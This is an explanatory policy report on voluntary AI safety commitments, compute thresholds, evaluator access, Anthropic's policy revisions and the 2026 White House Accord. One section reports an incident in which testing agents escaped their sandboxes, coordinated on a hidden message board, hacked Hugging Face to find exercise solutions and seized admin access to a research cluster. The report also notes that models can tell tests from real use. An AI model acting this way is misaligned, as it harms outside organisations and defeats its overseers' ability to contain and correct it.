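# Can voluntary industry arrangements replace mandatory rules on AI computing power and safety testing?

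## What would be limited, and what makes a limit voluntary or mandatory?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The same abilities can also help people break into a power company's network or work on a biological weapon, so governments and companies have looked for ways to hold a model back until someone has checked it. Some of these are required by law, but most still depend on the companies' own promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, described the management of AI risk as "largely voluntary".

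Can such voluntary arrangements achieve what mandatory rules would, and can they justify limits on developers who never agreed to them? The answers may differ, because a promise can work well among those who made it without giving them authority over anyone else.

### Where a limit can take hold

To build a model, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (a mathematical structure with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights) processes the data while an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the whole effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance through reinforcement learning,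 which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They test the model along the way, add filters and tools, and then release it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model later, but nobody can recall the weights once the developer publishes them for download.

Computing power, or compute, is the earliest point at which an outsider can intervene in AI development, and regulators can measure it more easily than they can measure danger. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips running without a break would need just under twelve days. Only a few companies could carry out frontier-scale training runs, and only once or twice a year, according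 to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for institutions modelled partly on nuclear arms control. A rule based on compute therefore burdens few firms. It can also apply before a model exists, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to examine. This is one reason why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a worldwide means of pausing AI, prefers compute rules to such tests.

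The measure is imperfect, though, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to risk over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around it. Developers can use more compute when the model answers a question instead of when they train it. They can adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. They can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a capable model this way for about $10,000, not counting pre-training. Distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. Compute limits therefore probably restrict the leading companies more effectively than those close behind them.

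Testing access is the other point of control. Researchers poorly understand how these models work internally, so the practical way to learn whether a model can find unknown software flaws is to have it try. In practice, outsiders' access depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes, and it has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Even good access leaves doubt, because some models can tell a test from real use, and performance in tests does not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

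A limit can apply to training, release, users or the supply of compute, and recent events include examples of the first three.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited both its own training and the release of a model. It delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs after its models broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In August, it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety policy, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, but still released it on September 3 with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

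OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities at launch, reserving them for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The US government had imposed a blunter limit in June. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order took effect on June 12 and the department revoked it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

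Limits on the supply of compute determine who can enter the field. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and the difficulty of obtaining enough chips would help deter others. Such a limit can stop a company that has not yet built a dangerous system, or any system.

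### Two meanings of access

People in AI policy debates often mean different things by "access". For an evaluator, it means permission to examine a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into what the evaluator may do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends in questions and reads the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word of output. "White-box" access opens the full internals and allows the evaluator to retrain the model. Evaluators have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The safety laboratory Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's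 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

These details matter because a hurried test from the outside can easily miss a dangerous ability, and the developer can then truthfully announce that outside experts looked and found nothing. The main drawbacks of deeper access are the risk that trade secrets leak and the staff time needed to prevent it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both with safeguards already common in other industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means in practice.

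For a smaller developer, access means being able to use chips, data centres and test facilities that it cannot afford to build. Safety rules can increase the need for this access. If every model above some threshold had to pass a costly examination before release, a company with a large safety department could pay for it, but even a careful start-up might have to give up unless somebody let it use the necessary equipment. An access rule could therefore oblige a frontier developer to admit evaluators, or oblige the owners of compute to serve smaller rivals. Neither obligation can replace the other, because admitting evaluators does not give the start-up any equipment, and sharing a data centre does not show that the owner's models are safe.

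### From a company's own policy to a statute

A commitment is voluntary if the law sets no penalty for the breach itself. The company can usually withdraw such a commitment, but if it breaks one, it can still lose staff, customers or a lawsuit over misleading statements. Several intermediate forms exist between a private policy and a statute.

| Form | Example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
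| A company's own policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the Astra delay | The company, which can rewrite it |
| A joint pledge | A coordinated pause that developers agree among themselves | The other companies in the agreement |
| A pledge brokered by government | The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 | Political attention and reputation |
| A code tied to a law | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code |
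| A statute with penalties | California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025 | Public enforcement and fines |

The form of a rule does not determine how demanding it is. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington research institute, found that state bills with modest duties close to existing industry practice had become law, while more demanding bills had failed. Outside testing is the clearest example. Earlier drafts of both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act required it, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law. California requires developers to produce a safety document and disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but using one is voluntary. A later Illinois law, S.B. 315, requires outside testing.

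The federal government has wavered between voluntary and mandatory limits. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly explored a government review before release. According to CSIS, the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, which lets participating companies give the government early access to their models. That same month, the administration used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Thus an administration that preferred voluntary testing was willing to use compulsion within days, under a legal power that Congress had not designed for AI models.

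A voluntary arrangement can replace a law, prepare for one or supplement one, and it should be judged by the job it is meant to do. An arrangement that replaces a law has to do everything the law would have done, including restraining companies that would rather not take part. One that prepares for a law has the easier task of producing working methods, experienced evaluators and some evidence before legislators act. When an arrangement supplements a law, the law fixes the duty and the industry works out technical detail that would become outdated in a statute. A pledge to hire auditors, for example, could succeed as preparation for a law but fail as a replacement for one. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and its pledges were still voluntary in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*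 (Stan, 2026). The accord leaves room for preparing for a law, since its text allows that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Five tests make it possible to compare a chief executive's promise with an act of parliament:

1. Whom does the arrangement cover? A pledge covers its signatories. Laws use thresholds of compute, spending or revenue, and these vary: CSIS found that the EU regime reaches more models than any current US state law.
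2. Who checks? The developer may check itself, hire an evaluator or answer to a public body. An evaluator whom the developer can dismiss is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.
3. What does a breach cost? The cost may be embarrassment, expulsion from a group, a fine or the loss of permission to operate. It has to be weighed against what the company gains by going ahead.
4. Who decides? Somebody must set the threshold and declare that a model has crossed it. With Astra, OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the assessment and chose the release date.
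5. Can those under the limit appeal? A company can revise its own policy, so it hardly needs an appeal. A start-up that cannot get chips because of a standard its competitors wrote needs one badly.

Mandatory rules can also fail these tests. The June order against Anthropic had the force of law, but it covered only one company's models, and the department that imposed it withdrew it within three weeks.

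### The events of July and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It reduced the models' safeguards to find the upper limit of their abilities. Large numbers of AI agents, which are copies of a model that plan and act by themselves, worked on separate exercises inside isolated virtual computers. The isolation failed because agents found flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet through it and used it as a message board. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their exercises, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and no person had directed the agents to do any of this.

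Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible, in a notice it later updated several times (OpenAI, 2026). Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises (METR, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

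OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The main difficulty it raises for designing limits is that the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A release gate, a rule that keeps a model off the market until it meets a condition, would not have covered it. OpenAI's internal checks also had gaps. One team noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the board existed. The independent investigators came in afterwards, by arrangement with the company.

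Calls for restraint soon followed. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd", and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his departure (Axios 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slower pace, with outside evaluators inside each company (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general direction (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs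 hit the brakes*).

None of them had yet agreed on what "slow" would mean. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies under them. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law to begin work on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected in a reply that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that rules for such a consequential technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

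## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

When the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, their companies had been signing safety pledges for three years. Their record on those pledges is a basis for judging the new promises, but it is patchy because most of it consists of what the companies chose to publish about themselves.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

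In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to let outside experts do the same. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They promised to develop ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

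The scope of the commitments changed between July and September, as Wang, Huang and colleagues show in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model would have promised very little. In September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

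Sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, so the Seoul pledge reached well beyond the United States. It covered risk management, accountability and openness. Its central promise was that each company would have a safety framework, a written policy on how it will handle the risks of its most advanced models.

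The White House set up no way to check whether the companies that signed its voluntary commitments kept them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to Biden. Only some said plainly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection stood by its commitments, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments, but the administration that had asked for them was no longer in office.

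### A scorecard for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, such as having an "insider threat detection program". They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only what companies had themselves disclosed by December 31, 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

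Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no judgements, and the researchers attribute much of it to the wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "protect children".

The average score was 53% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

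| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly got the points by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
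| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed non-public sharing with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

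Both figures in the last row come from Wang and colleagues, who give Palantir no points for weight security in one place and full marks in another. Whichever figure is right, companies showed less evidence of keeping their promise on weight security than any other promise.

These scores measure disclosure. A company may protect its model weights well without saying how, since a detailed description would help a thief, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as a broken promise. But secrecy explains only part of the result. Every weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Companies had also promised to report publicly. Eleven of the 16 showed no published safety evaluation of their flagship model, and for those building models within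 the pledge's scope, this comes close to breaking that promise.

The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave a company credit for a constructive step even when it also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

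It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, while those who joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit with the July signatories' ordinary business. If so, part of their score reflects things they would have done without promising the White House.

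### Anthropic's promise to pause

The companies' own safety policies contain more specific promises than anything they signed for a government. Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with theirs. It set out a series of rising AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of dangerous ability with the safeguards a model with that ability would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The original wording was slightly softer, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous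 AI development*.

The part of Anthropic's policy that ties stricter protections to more dangerous capabilities worked as designed in May 2025. Evaluators found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might be able to help a novice build a biological weapon, and Anthropic released it under the stricter ASL-3 protections, which none of its earlier models had triggered.

Anthropic also dropped a related promise. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next danger looked like before getting close to it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 without fully doing so. The policy then in force included broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had said it would prepare first. A spokesperson called the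 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, and readers could find the change only by opening a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). A board member wrote that the company preferred responding flexibly to binding itself in advance. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) instead emphasized how much it had learned in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more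 transparent.

Anthropic replaced the pause mostly with a duty to explain itself. It would publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a roadmap of safety goals. Large advances in capability would need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic would also "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of the risk reports. The new text separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should have to do. The blogger thezvi called the provisions "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*.

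Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's earlier post on the same rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether it did depends partly on whether the promise had always been conditional on rivals making similar ones. In the forum discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy would evolve, but never that it applied only if every other company adopted something like it. The participant argued that if Anthropic had meant that, it could have written the condition into the policy. This seems right. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and fast-moving rivals make it expensive. Anthropic must have foreseen that situation in 2023.

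### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but still delayed training its next model nine months later. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, which is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January. These details come from a Japanese-language Mynavi News report, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

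Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did so less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and its chief executive wrote of "costly delays". He called the six-week pause a precaution and said no particular security or safety risk had prompted it.

OpenAI also held back. It stopped training its Astra model for a little more than two weeks, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, AP reported.

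Companies have kept some written promises on schedule. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with the reward programme's results from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had set the standard in advance and it archived the original wording beside the result.

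AI companies have had more trouble keeping a promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credited both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but found that the access fell short of the full promise because the companies still had trade secrets to protect.

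Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. The company warned in an amended stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and stated in a second amendment on November 10 that it had. Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models. A technical document dated one day earlier stated that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The disclosure in the prospectus was still unusually candid, and Anthropic made it in a document where the law punishes false statements to investors.

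These events are evidence against a close link between what a company promises and what it does. Anthropic delayed training when no promise required it, and removed a promise before it had to act on it. Its leaders' view of the risk at the time and public alarm after the July break-in mattered more than its promises. A voluntary delay can do real good, but the company can also end it, so a rival or a regulator cannot base plans on it.

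Anthropic's proposals suggest how much delay a company will accept voluntarily. It is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, though security and safety work may continue. The law its chief executive wants would require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for large advances, which the authorities could extend. So the company is prepared to wait on its own for about a fifth as long as it would if its competitors had to wait too.

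### Should a safety policy be free to change?

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) contains the best defence of these revisions, though it predates most of them. Karnofsky argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that companies should not wait for it but should publish rough commitments early, try them, notice what fails and improve them, much as they do with their products. Karnofsky expected such policies to be vague and thinly justified at first, and thought critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

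This argument has considerable merit, because a company that could never amend a promise would make very cautious ones, and some early thresholds were bound to be wrong. According to GovAI, the company frameworks also became a foundation for California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic does well on Karnofsky's measure of how often a framework is revised, having gone from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026.

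But the argument covers only changes that follow from better knowledge of the risk. The revision of the ASL-4 promise might qualify, since Anthropic said it had reconsidered how the levels should work. Removing the pause is harder to justify this way, because the executive's reason was that competitors were moving fast. Competition means a pause would hurt the company more, but it isn't evidence that the danger had shrunk. Someone could reply that Anthropic had learned that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. That may be true, but it is an argument for rules that bind every company, and it doesn't help those who had relied on the original promise.

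Two facts help to separate learning from convenience: who approved a change, and whether outsiders heard about it beforehand.

Anthropic's leaders could amend the policy whenever they wished, without the consent of any government, customer or outside evaluator. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust include people who do not run the company from day to day, but both are part of Anthropic's own structure, and a board member was among those who publicly defended dropping the pause.

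Anthropic has a mixed record of giving notice when it changes its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, the day it was announced. The company deserves credit for explaining its reasons openly and at length, but anyone who had taken a job or shaped a bill in reliance on the old text learned of the change only once it was in force. The ASL-4 change was even less visible. Anthropic does better with its roadmap goals, because it keeps dated copies of old versions and logs its changes.

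A company could bind itself somewhat more tightly by publishing proposed changes to its safety rules a month or two before they take effect, and by applying the old rules to any model already in training. It could still learn from experience and correct mistakes, but it could not loosen a rule just as the rule was about to constrain it, which is the case that worries critics most.

### The Accord, clause by clause

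The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 (the Accord) is the newest joint promise and has the most political backing. It is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its terms fit on one page. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable.

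| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
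| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to have the committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance |

The first layer's wording on hacking responds to real incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Because this layer applies during training as well as deployment, it would cover a research prototype like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, which is a real advance on the 2023 commitments. However, none of the four layers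 explicitly covers the theft of model weights, the subject on which companies had shown the least in 2024.

The third layer is narrower than it looks, because the auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company chooses to scan one conversation in a thousand for signs of a biological plot, an auditor can truthfully report that it does so. The Accord lets the company decide whether that is enough.

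The Accord leaves room for a later law and commits the companies to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise competition law concerns.

Six companies signed the Accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the 2023 White House commitments. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed those commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord.

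The Accord has considerable gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor chosen by the government and no single method of testing. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and nobody is required to publish the report. The Accord sets no penalty for a breach and does not explicitly give anyone, including the auditor and the board committee, the power to stop a training run or a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth.

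AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the Accord balanced regulation with room for innovation.

The December timetable makes the promises easier to check and shows that the administration is following up, which the Biden White House had no mechanism to do. The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because each company should hire its auditor by the end of December but need not have minimum standards until a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work with few standards to audit against. The standards are also "internal", so it is unclear whether the six companies will share one minimum or each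 set its own.

Wang and colleagues recommended that the next pledge state exactly what counts as fulfilment, fit its promises to each company's role, and let the public verify the result, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. The Accord's text does none of these things. The six signatories could still publish such reports voluntarily, and the six-month mark would fall at the end of March 2027. Anthropic already keeps a public page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

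### The Accord against the five tests

The Accord has narrower coverage than the pledges before it. Six American companies signed it, while 16 companies from several countries made pledges in Seoul. The Accord states that "every company is responsible" for developing its technology safely, but this does not bind companies that did not sign. Mistral and Zhipu, which took part in Seoul, did not sign it. Neither did Cohere, whose chief executive had objected to rules written by a small group of companies.

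On paper, the checking is better than in 2023, because an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors are both improvements on a company's word alone. But the company chooses the auditor, and nothing in the Accord stops it from dropping an auditor who reports problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, can test some models under separate agreements, but the Accord gives it no role.

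A company that broke its commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps lose the president's goodwill. That goodwill may matter a lot to firms that need government contracts, export permissions and sites for data centres. But its loss is an unpredictable penalty, and it depends on an administration that wants the industry to move fast. A lawsuit over misleading statements is conceivable, but a court would have little basis for ruling that a company misled anyone by promising "robust" controls or stating an "aim" to hold a meeting.

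Each company also decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to train or release. This was the case with Astra before the Accord, and the Accord does not change it. At most, a board committee will now hear about the decision from someone other than the managers who made it.

Appeals hardly matter to the six signatories, who can change their internal standards or leave the Accord, but they could matter a great deal to smaller developers. If customers or insurers come to expect the standards that the six develop at their regular meetings, or a future law requires them, smaller developers will have to meet rules that they had no part in writing. The Accord gives them no seat at those meetings and no way to object.

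## Why would a company break a voluntary agreement or stay outside it?

The six signatories of the Accord can leave it whenever they like, and other developers never have to join. A company may leave or stay out even if its managers sincerely want AI development to slow down, because it can free-ride on its rivals' restraint. When rivals hold back, the risk of a disaster falls for everyone, including a company that carries on at full speed and uses the time to win customers.

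Many people in the industry think competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from doing so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article's title calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

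### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace (develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up) or to race. The points below stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, market position and its own safety. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

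If B paces, A gets 6 points by pacing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 3 by racing. Racing earns A 2 more points in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, although both could have had 6 by pacing. Signing a pledge beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs in the table.

A penalty lowers the expected payoff from racing. Let p be the chance that a racing company gets caught and F the penalty it then pays. A company that races while its rival paces expects 8 − pF, so pacing is at least as good only if pF is at least 2. With a 50% chance of getting caught, F must be at least 4. With a 10% chance, it must be at least 20, more than twice the 8 the company could gain by racing. Poor inspection therefore requires very harsh penalties, which voluntary agreements rarely have.

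Now suppose that a rushed model could cause an accident that hurts its own developer along with everyone else. This lowers the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 5, and for simplicity the other numbers stay the same. If B paces, A now does better by pacing too (6 against 5). If B races, A still does better by racing (3 against 1). A wants to do whatever B does, so everything depends on how likely A thinks B is to pace. Call that probability q:

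- Pacing gives A an average of 6q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 5q.
- Racing gives A an average of 5q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 2q.

If each developer believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will pace, pacing is at least as good for each as not pacing, and both can pace without any penalty.

The two versions call for different remedies. In the free-rider version, where the lone racer's payoff is 8, A would race even if it knew that B was pacing, so better information about B would not stop it. In the accident version, A would pace if it knew that B was pacing. Trust and verification are therefore enough among companies that would rather pace together than race ahead alone, but a company that would rather race ahead needs a penalty to deter it. A penalty can also support trust in the accident version, where an expected penalty of 1 point means A needs to be only one-third confident that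 B will pace, rather than two-thirds.

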